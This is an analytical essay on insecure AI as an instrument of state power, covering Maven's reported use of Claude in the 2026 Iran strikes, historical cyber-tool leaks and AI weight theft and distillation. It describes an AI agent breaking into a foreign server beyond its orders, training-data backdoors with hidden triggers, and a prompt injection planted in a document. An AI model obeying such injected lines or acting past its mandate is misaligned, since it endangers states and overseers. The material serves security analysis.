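# Insecure AI as an Instrument of State: Effects on War, Espionage and the Balance of Power

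## When a state relies on an AI system that others can reach

In relations between states, AI is insecure when a government depends on it and people outside that government's control can reach it. Armed forces and intelligence services now use commercial AI models to sort intelligence, pick targets, write software and draft paperwork. A rival that gains access to such a model may be able to copy it, tamper with it, feed it false information or shut it down. Sometimes the rival doesn't need to break in, because the company that sells to a government also sells to the public.

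The systems discussed here use general-purpose AI models. Earlier military AI usually did one job, such as finding vehicles in aerial photographs, and its developers trained it on examples of that job. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks because its developers trained it on a far broader range of text, computer code and other material. The best-known type is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built on large language models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

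A trained model consists of numbers called weights. Training, which sets their values, takes vast computing power, while running the finished model takes much less. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker and train it further for other purposes. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access. A defence ministry that buys this access therefore relies on a model that a company made and still controls, and often on computers that a company runs.

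An AI agent is a model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a database login, and takes many steps without a person directing each one. A model by itself only produces answers, so misleading it results in a wrong answer that a person may still catch, whereas an agent that has been misled may delete a file or send a message.

### Insecure, unsafe, dangerous

Security engineers try to protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has altered the system, and availability means that it works when its owner needs it. Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, sorts deliberate attacks on AI by these three properties and separates them from safety risks, which come from the limits of the technology and involve no attacker.

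An AI system is insecure if outsiders can learn from it, alter it, mislead it, disable it or use it for their own purposes. It is unsafe if it makes mistakes without an enemy causing them. In 2024 the target-recognition software in Maven, the Pentagon system described below, reportedly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). This is a safety problem because no enemy caused the errors. It would become a security problem if an enemy learned of it and moved its tanks in a snowstorm to avoid being identified.

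Puscas also points to a problem with the people who use the system. Automation bias is the habit of accepting what a machine recommends, and an officer who has stopped checking will miss both accidental errors and planted ones. The two can also look the same from the outside. When a wrong building appears on a target list, the cause may be sabotage or an outdated map, which was the cause given in Central Command's preliminary assessment of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Investigators have to rule out sabotage before they can conclude that the map was at fault.

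A secure system can also be dangerous. A government whose targeting software makes no mistakes and cannot be reached by outsiders can still use it to start a war of conquest. Better security would not prevent that and might make it more likely, since a government that trusts its system completely may be readier to use it.

### Six ways such a system can fail its owner

Take two rival states, A and B. A relies on a general-purpose model, and B would like to profit from that.

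**Theft** is a failure of confidentiality. B's spies copy the weights of the model that A's intelligence service uses to sort intercepted messages. A still has its model and may not notice the theft. B now has the same tool without paying to train it. B can also test its copy for as long as it likes, find out which messages the model tends to overlook, and write its own messages so that A's model is likely to miss them. Theft can therefore make other failures on this list easier to cause.

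**Hidden alteration** is a failure of integrity. While a contractor is preparing a model for A's army, someone paid by B slips material into the training data. The finished model passes every test, but it labels any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof as a lorry. B paints that mark on its missile launchers. Planting material in training data is called data poisoning, and hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor.

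**Misleading inputs** also attack integrity, but here B corrupts what goes into the model and leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, B posts a document where A's agents are likely to collect it, and includes a line telling any AI model that reads it to report that B's armoured brigade has gone home. If the model treats that line as an instruction instead of as evidence, B's attack has worked. Specialists call this prompt injection. B has to guess what A's system will read, but doesn't need a spy in a laboratory.

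**Disablement** is a failure of availability. On the morning B's troops cross the border, A's planning staff can no longer use the model because B has cut off the data centre that runs it. The officers who used to do the work by hand moved to other jobs long ago. A would be in much the same position if the supplier had withdrawn the model for its own reasons.

In the last two cases, the model's secrets are intact, nobody has altered it, and it works, but A has lost control over who uses it or what it does.

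**Hostile use through ordinary accounts** is the simplest case. A company in A sells access to its model to anyone who can pay. B's hackers sign up under false names and have the model write software for breaking into A's ministries, so B can use a product of A's own industry against A without stealing it.

**Action nobody ordered** begins inside state A. An officer tells an AI agent to find weaknesses in A's military network. The agent follows a connection it should have left alone and breaks into a server in state B. B's technicians see an intrusion coming from A's armed forces.

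Under the strict definition, this last case is a safety failure, since no outsider was involved. It belongs with the others because B still has to work out whether A ordered the intrusion, whether it was an accident, or whether a third party had taken over A's agent, which would be insecurity in the ordinary sense. A may not know either, and its denial would sound the same in every case.

Some of these failures are also harder to exploit than others. Stealing weights or poisoning training data requires access to the people and machines that make the model, which only a capable intelligence service is likely to get. Opening an account or publishing a misleading document takes very few resources, so even a weak state can do either.

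### Maven

This matters because governments rely on AI for important work. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the American armed forces use for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 with software for searching drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor.

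The fullest public account of Maven, the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, draws on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents. American drones and satellites were collecting far more data than analysts could look at, and the data sat in systems that did not connect. Maven was meant to help analysts keep up. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

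In outline, the system works like this:

1. Maven draws in data from many sources, among them satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals, and puts it all on one map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it from 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person confirms or rejects the label.
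3. The user selects a target. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by such things as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
5. Sensors watch the result, and the damage reports go back into the system.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that officers previously needed eight or nine separate systems for this and moved detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison comes from an assessment favourable to the system. But a staff that small depends heavily on the software, because 20 people could not do the same work by hand if it failed.

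Language models were a late addition to this design. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks through a layer of its software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS describes two main additions. Analysts can ask the system questions in ordinary language and request possible courses of action, and the model can look for patterns over time across thousands of computer vision detections. Other tools let users upload documents for analysis, build assistants for their own unit, or check the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but no published measurement accompanies either number.

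### What the model did in Iran and Venezuela

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before Maven existed.

Officials have spoken more openly about the system than about the language model inside it. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video reported by DefenseScoop that advanced AI tools could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. By then his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said in a report carried by Jewish World Review that the tools did a first screening of incoming data, which left analysts free to verify. In September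 Stanley credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), or about 340 a day.

Most of what is known about Claude's contribution comes from anonymous sources. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used the model for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Two people told the Washington Post that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. The tools also assessed strikes afterwards. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives a similar account, in which commanders ask the combined system for lists of radar stations or missile batteries and receive new lists within minutes of an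 attack.

These reports are consistent with one another and with what Palantir has shown of its software, but they are weak on which part of the system did what. "Maven, powered by Claude" could mean that the language model found a target, or that computer vision found it and the language model put it in a list. Defense One (2026) objected for this reason to talk of a "Claude-based system" choosing what to bomb, and pointed out that the chatbot was one part of a larger platform. George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted in the first week of the war that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. There is now official confirmation that Maven had used Claude. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that the military had moved all its Maven work off Anthropic's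 models months before.

The strike totals need similar care because they measure how fast the whole force worked, with two air forces flying and planning that began before the war. The totals alone are not enough to work out how many targets the same force would have hit without a language model.

Less is known about Venezuela, where American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had used Claude in the operation through Palantir's software, according to The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026). The tasks Claude performed have not been made public.

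None of these accounts mentions Iranian tampering with Maven, but the system's design offers an enemy several openings. Many of its feeds watch the enemy, so the enemy can influence what they show. The language tools accept documents that users upload, and some of those documents will have come from outside. All of Maven's language functions relied on a single company's model, so one hidden alteration or one outage would have affected every command that used them. Buyers also cannot always inspect what they have bought. According to the Brennan Center, the Army warned in 2025 that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the arms maker Anduril was a "black box" in which it could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to data. The Army has apparently dealt with that problem.

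The Pentagon's attempt to change suppliers showed how firmly it had come to rely on one. After it broke with Anthropic in February over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Central Command was still using Claude in Iran within hours of a presidential order to stop. Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), put the end of use in early October. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the quarrel. The replacement took seven months on a timetable the government controlled, but an enemy who disabled the model would not give that much notice.

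Meanwhile Maven has kept gaining users, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, when James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said that the Pentagon was extending it to all commands and the National Guard. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every unit (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO allies use it too.

### GenAI.mil and everyday work

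Far more people use AI for office work than for targeting. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where soldiers, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models. It began with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) explains that these models may handle sensitive but unclassified information. Typical tasks are planning papers, logistics, policy documents and travel forms.

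Mazol said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the site and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. By his count, roughly 80,000 had used it at all before the current administration took office. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) also reports that staff had built 100,000 agents by the spring. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total of 1.7 million unless officials are counting differently. By either count, more than half of the largest defence bureaucracy in the West has tried the tools within ten months.

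People who have tried an AI system don't necessarily depend on it. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil would not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox, and that he got as far in 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. His account seems at odds with the 100,000 agents, which suggests that what staff can do varies a good deal from office to office. If GenAI.mil stopped working, most of its users would probably be slower and annoyed, but losing Maven in the middle of an air campaign would be much more serious.

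An outsider could still learn a great deal from unclassified work, since supply orders and travel plans can reveal where a force is going. Mazol said that the Pentagon also intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. During the Iran war, technologists working beside the staff of Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment, prototyped dozens of apps, including AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). In October the Pentagon began a trial of AI for managing the classification of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A model with that job would be a valuable target, because an enemy who altered it could cause secrets to be sent out marked as harmless, without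 having to steal any files.

### Other states

Israel is the nearest parallel. Five people told the Washington Post that the Israeli military also used Maven against Iran (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An Israeli official said the military had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March. The report mentions Claude only in connection with the American version of Maven, so it does not establish that a language model helped choose Israel's targets in Iran.

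Israel's better-known AI system, Lavender, is older and narrower. Israeli forces used it in Gaza to score individuals on how likely they were to be militants, and nothing in the descriptions of it suggests a general-purpose model. The rules required an operator to check each name, but The Soufan Center cites reporting that the checks were minimal even though the system produced many false positives. With so little checking, operators would have been unlikely to notice if an enemy had corrupted such a system.

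The record on Ukraine is thin. The Brennan Center lists it among the places where Maven has been used, along with Iraq, Syria and Yemen, but doesn't specify who operated the system there or whether a language model was involved. China and Russia disclose much less about their military AI than American officials do. Nothing public about either is nearly as detailed as the user counts and working descriptions available for the United States, so no one outside those governments can say with confidence how much their forces would lose if a model failed. The American case is well documented partly because the Pentagon and its contractors like to publicize it, and adversaries can read the same material.

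## Earlier state hacking tools that were stolen, copied or turned

Armed forces have used large language models on classified networks for about two years, too short a time to show what usually happens when a rival gets hold of one. Older secret tools have a much longer record. Four cases are unusually well documented because researchers analyzed the code or reporters obtained the files: a worm that spread beyond its target, an exploit that enemies reused, a backdoor that someone else took over, and a cipher company secretly owned by the spy agencies that were reading its customers' messages.

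An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into the computer running it. Once the program's maker knows about the flaw, it can issue a patch to fix it, but the patch protects only those who install it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most outside experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged it. The computers that controlled the plant's machinery had no internet connection, so the worm had to reach them on USB sticks that people carried in.

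*W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), a report from the security company Symantec, describes how Stuxnet worked. The worm spread through USB sticks and local networks, exploiting four Windows flaws that Microsoft had not patched, until it reached a computer used to program industrial controllers. If the equipment matched the intended target, the worm rewrote the controllers' code and hid the change from the operators. The analysts guessed that five to ten core developers had spent about six months building it, and that they had tested it on a replica of the target.

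The attackers planted the worm at five organisations in Iran, starting in June 2009. Each copy kept a log of the computers it had passed through, which let analysts trace 12,000 infections back to ten original ones. By late September 2010, the worm had infected about 100,000 computers in more than 155 countries, with roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) explains that every infection began outside the plant, at firms with close links to the nuclear programme. The worm travelled from those firms both to Natanz and to the rest of the world. The logs therefore contradict the popular account that it escaped from Natanz, and its wider spread was a side effect of how it was delivered to the plant. Symantec later found an older version, in circulation by November 2007, that travelled only inside project files for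 the controllers' programming software and spread much less. Whoever wrote the later versions seems to have accepted more exposure in return for a better chance of reaching the target.

The worm's sabotage code was written for one installation, so infection elsewhere mostly meant cleaning a computer, not replacing machinery. But the spread ended the worm's secrecy, because a tool that has to pass through other people's computers to reach its target will eventually reach someone who can analyze it. A small security firm, Virusblokada, reported the worm in June 2010, and in August Microsoft began patching the flaws it exploited.

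### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was a Windows exploit belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying service. The agency used it for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. One former employee called the intelligence it gathered "unreal". In the early years, NSA hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target, partly because the exploit tended to crash the computers it attacked. Some officials asked whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. Another former employee said that an enemy using the exploit against the United States could have put the entire Defense Department at risk.

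In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Who they were and how they got the files is still not publicly known. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. On 14 April (CERT-EU, 2019) the group released another batch, which included EternalBlue. The Shadow Brokers had published working exploits that a novice could use, whereas a description of the flaw alone would have taken skill to turn into a weapon.

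WannaCry appeared four weeks later, on 12 May. Its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that spread it automatically, locked the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which looked at the damage to England's National Health Service. It disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts. The worm locked staff out of devices in 34 of them, and the other 46 had other problems, for example because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments and operations, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. The damage would have been greater if a researcher had not triggered a kill switch in the worm that evening. The patch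 was already two months old, and the health service's digital arm had sent urgent warnings in March and April, but every infected organisation was running Windows computers that were unpatched or unsupported.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), prosecutors accused Russian military intelligence of releasing it and put the losses of three victims at nearly $1 billion. One victim, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, could not use its cardiology, radiology and surgery computers for about a week. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), which also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) traces parts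 of WannaCry and NotPetya to the leaked tools. If the American government identified the attackers correctly, two of its adversaries used its own tools in attacks within eleven weeks of their publication, and American firms were among the victims.

When a state uses a hacking tool against a competent enemy, the enemy can learn how it works, even if nobody steals it. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a spying group, which other researchers link to China, that was using a version of an NSA tool by 31 March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec thought the group had most likely rebuilt the tool from network traffic it captured, perhaps during an NSA attack. The group also added its own exploit for a Windows flaw that Microsoft did not patch until 2019. In a separate case, Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* reports strong evidence that APT31, a Chinese group,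 had the actual NSA-linked exploit files.

After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles (Fortune, 2017). The comparison is too mild in one respect, because a thief can fire a stolen missile only once and its owner will notice the theft, while any number of people can copy an exploit without taking it from its owner. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, replied to critics that telling vendors about every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament".

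### The Juniper backdoor

In the Juniper case the intruders took over a weakness that was already in the product. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. Dual EC, a random-number generator designed by the NSA, uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point, and nobody knows a practical way to find the number from the two points.

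The generator keeps a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result as its random output, then multiplies P by s to get its next secret. Suppose whoever chose the constants P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. Multiplying the output by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which is the generator's next secret. From then on, that person can predict every output and every key made from those outputs. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007.

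Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, put Dual EC into its NetScreen firewalls in 2008 anyway. The Pentagon had made some future contracts conditional on it, according to a former intelligence official and three employees quoted in Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). As precautions, Juniper used its own value of Q in place of the NSA's and meant to pass the output through a second generator that would hide the pattern. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that a programming error kept the second generator from running. Juniper has never explained how it chose Q, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone held the matching d.

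In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a value of their own, changing almost nothing else. They could presumably read the encrypted traffic of the product Juniper shipped for the next three years, until the company announced the discovery in December 2015. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a NetScreen device, installing a Q for which they knew d, and decrypting connections they had recorded. They explain that nobody had noticed the change because, to anyone without d, the altered generator's output looks exactly as random as the original's, so no test of the output could have exposed it.

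Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling". In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, Juniper Networks (2020) blamed an unnamed nation-state unit and said the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. That may be true of the break-in, but it doesn't address what the intruders could do once inside. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding a backdoor to a clean product generally takes extensive changes that somebody may spot, while here the intruders only had to replace one constant and its matching test value.

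The damage is unknown. NetScreen's customers included telecommunications companies and American military agencies, but no victim apart from Juniper is publicly known, and Juniper told customers they could not find out whether anyone had read their traffic. The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". If the NSA ever had such exclusive access at Juniper, it lost it once someone else could edit the code. Schneier on Security's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products* (2020) quotes a Reuters report that the agency must now weigh the possible fallout before it seeks a backdoor and arrange for some warning if adversaries find it.

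### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) used the CIA's classified history to show that the two agencies had the machines designed so that they could break the codes. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Americans used decoded messages to follow Iran's leadership during the 1979 hostage crisis and to pass Argentine military secrets to Britain during the Falklands War. The BND left in the early 1990s because it feared exposure, but the CIA continued until 2018.

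The secret held despite some strong hints. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, and the CIA's history called the publicity devastating. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the firm's Western ties and never bought from it. Most customers had no more than suspicions and kept buying.

*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 who owned Crypto AG. It collected technical details of the firm's weak machines, later with American consent, so that it too could break their encryption. The committee believes that the Swiss government itself never received a weak machine, partly because Swiss officials could inspect or even influence the designs. For decades, the owners could read the traffic of customers who had no such access.

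### From exploits to models

None of the four cases set off a war, though scholars disagree about what that proves. Their main weakness as a guide to AI is that exploits go stale. *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) describes cyber weapons as impermanent, because they work well only until defenders learn of them and patch the flaw. EternalBlue shows how long that can take, but an exploit still loses its value over time. A stolen model doesn't depend on any particular flaw. Oesch and colleagues write that in cyber warfare "skill is the weapon", and a thief who takes a model's weights gets its skill. If the model is good at finding holes in software, it can look for new ones after every patch, and its maker can't send out an update that makes the thief's copy worse.

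The maker can still release a better model, and defenders who use it may find and fix the holes that the stolen copy would have found. The copy therefore becomes less useful for hacking with each release, but it still translates intercepted messages as well as it did on the day of the theft. Unlike a patched exploit, a stolen model keeps working, though its value depends on what the other side has.

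A frontier model also costs more to run than EternalBlue, which ran on ordinary computers and let WannaCry spread using its victims' own machines. A frontier model needs expensive specialised chips, and an intelligence service would need a data centre to run thousands of copies at once. A leaked model would therefore be unlikely to spread suddenly through ordinary computers as WannaCry did. States and companies that already had the chips would benefit first, although the need for chips offers less protection as the cost of running models falls.

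The lesson from Stuxnet needs the most adjustment of the four. Weights sit on servers and don't copy themselves between offices in normal use. But an AI agent acts on whatever systems it can reach, and may lack a check like the one that limited Stuxnet's sabotage to one installation.

Enemies can reuse a state's AI models as they have reused its hacking tools, and this may be harder to detect. Symantec could recognise NSA-linked code because Buckeye had left it on victims' computers, whereas a stolen model stays on the thief's own machines and victims see only its output. A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers without access to the weights. This method, known as distillation, is similar to rebuilding a hacking tool from captured traffic.

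An enemy could also take over a backdoor in a model, though probably not in the same way. No single constant in a model is known to work like Juniper's Q, so re-keying the backdoor would normally require further training. But an enemy who discovered the trigger could use it without any retraining. Juniper could fix the problem with a patch, whereas a government might have to replace the whole model, which took the Pentagon seven months when it dropped Claude.

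The Crypto AG lesson applies most directly, because a company that hosts a model is in a better position than Crypto AG's owners were. The CIA had to intercept a message before it could decode it, but the host receives its customers' questions and documents directly. A government with power over the host could read them for years without leaving a trace on the customer's side. Customers can prevent this by running an open-weight model on their own computers, though the model could still contain a backdoor. As with Crypto AG, the wariest rivals will probably refuse to buy, which leaves allies and neutral countries the most exposed. The Swiss committee concluded that a government should not buy its encryption from foreign suppliers, because it can check only what companies develop and build at home. Few governments could follow that advice with frontier models, since most of their developers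 are American or Chinese.

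## Theft and copying of AI models

A rival can copy another country's AI abilities by taking a model's weights, its training methods or its answers. The weights are the finished model. The training methods include the network's design, how its developers chose their data and the techniques they applied after the main training run. Anyone with an account can collect the model's answers and use them for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the first.

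### What each kind of theft provides

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model at once, without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focused on weights because they contain the result of every expensive step in making a model. It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Besides the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it.

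A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, although it does not give the thief a model to run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model towards answers people prefer. A rival that obtained the technique before its inventors published it could have made any language model it built much more usable. However, a thief needs its own chips, data and engineers to benefit from a stolen method.

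By a rough calculation, a rival that stole a year's improvements in methods would gain about five months of overall progress. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. Developers also used about five times as much computing power each year, making the combined gain about fifteenfold. At that pace, a threefold gain takes about 0.4 years, or five months. If methods have improved faster since 2023, stealing them would help a rival more.

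Distillation doesn't require a break-in, but it does require the ability to query the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes copying campaigns against the company's public models but none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. A government that wants an unreleased model has to steal it, steal the methods behind it, or wait for its release.

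Outsiders can't easily tell how closely a distilled model matches the original. In experiments, Anthropic found that training on fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected produced large gains. It also found that a copy can help with hacking or biology even if the collected answers contain little about either, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, and outsiders have not publicly repeated these experiments.

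### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging how well a developer protects its weights comes from the 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 distinct ways to get at weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote it. The scale has five levels, defined by the attackers a developer could probably keep out:

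- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional criminals who look for easy targets and put moderate effort into each.
- **SL3:** organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** the routine operations of the most capable state hacking services.
- **SL5:** the same services when they make this target a top priority.

Developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. If either estimate is right, these companies, which also supply the Pentagon's models, can stop most criminals but could not count on stopping a major intelligence service.

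Several things keep developers from moving up the scale. Customers need the models online, so a company can't lock the weights in an isolated building. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes security teams that want better protection but are trying not to slow down development. Developers have also counted on the size of the weights, which run to terabytes, to make copying slow and noticeable. But *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates from tests on small models that compression could cut the copying time from months to days.

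Methods are harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights in a few guarded places, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff, and an employee could give away an important one in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that keeping methods from the best state intelligence services might require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Many researchers would find it hard to work under these restrictions.

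*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) concludes that no company can handle state attackers alone. Experts consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring it business. The conclusion still fits RAND's scale, in which SL4 and SL5 concern defense against governments. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, but no developer has publicly shown that it meets the standard.

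### What intruders have reached so far

As of early December 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. The known losses are leaks. RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a foreign state.

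The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. The intruders at Juniper went unnoticed for three years, and a developer that discovered a theft of weights might prefer not to announce it.

Most known intrusions reached people and messages, from which a thief could learn methods and plans. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested* that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Even if the charge is true, it doesn't show that a foreign government was involved.

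Also in October, researchers at a security start-up called Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's report *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for reporting flaws. Unlike Cathedral, an intelligence service with the same access would have kept the intrusion secret and continued searching.

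In an earlier breach, in April 2026, an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor to use Mythos Preview on the day its restricted release began. A company can cut off such users once it notices them, but it cannot cut off someone who holds a copy of the weights. Employees are another route to theft. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) cites the case of a former Google engineer whom American prosecutors indicted in 2024.

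### Distillation on a large scale

Public evidence is much stronger for distillation than for weight theft. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of running coordinated distillation campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied such accusations and said that Beijing values intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

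CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that on 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the companies had been collecting answers from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

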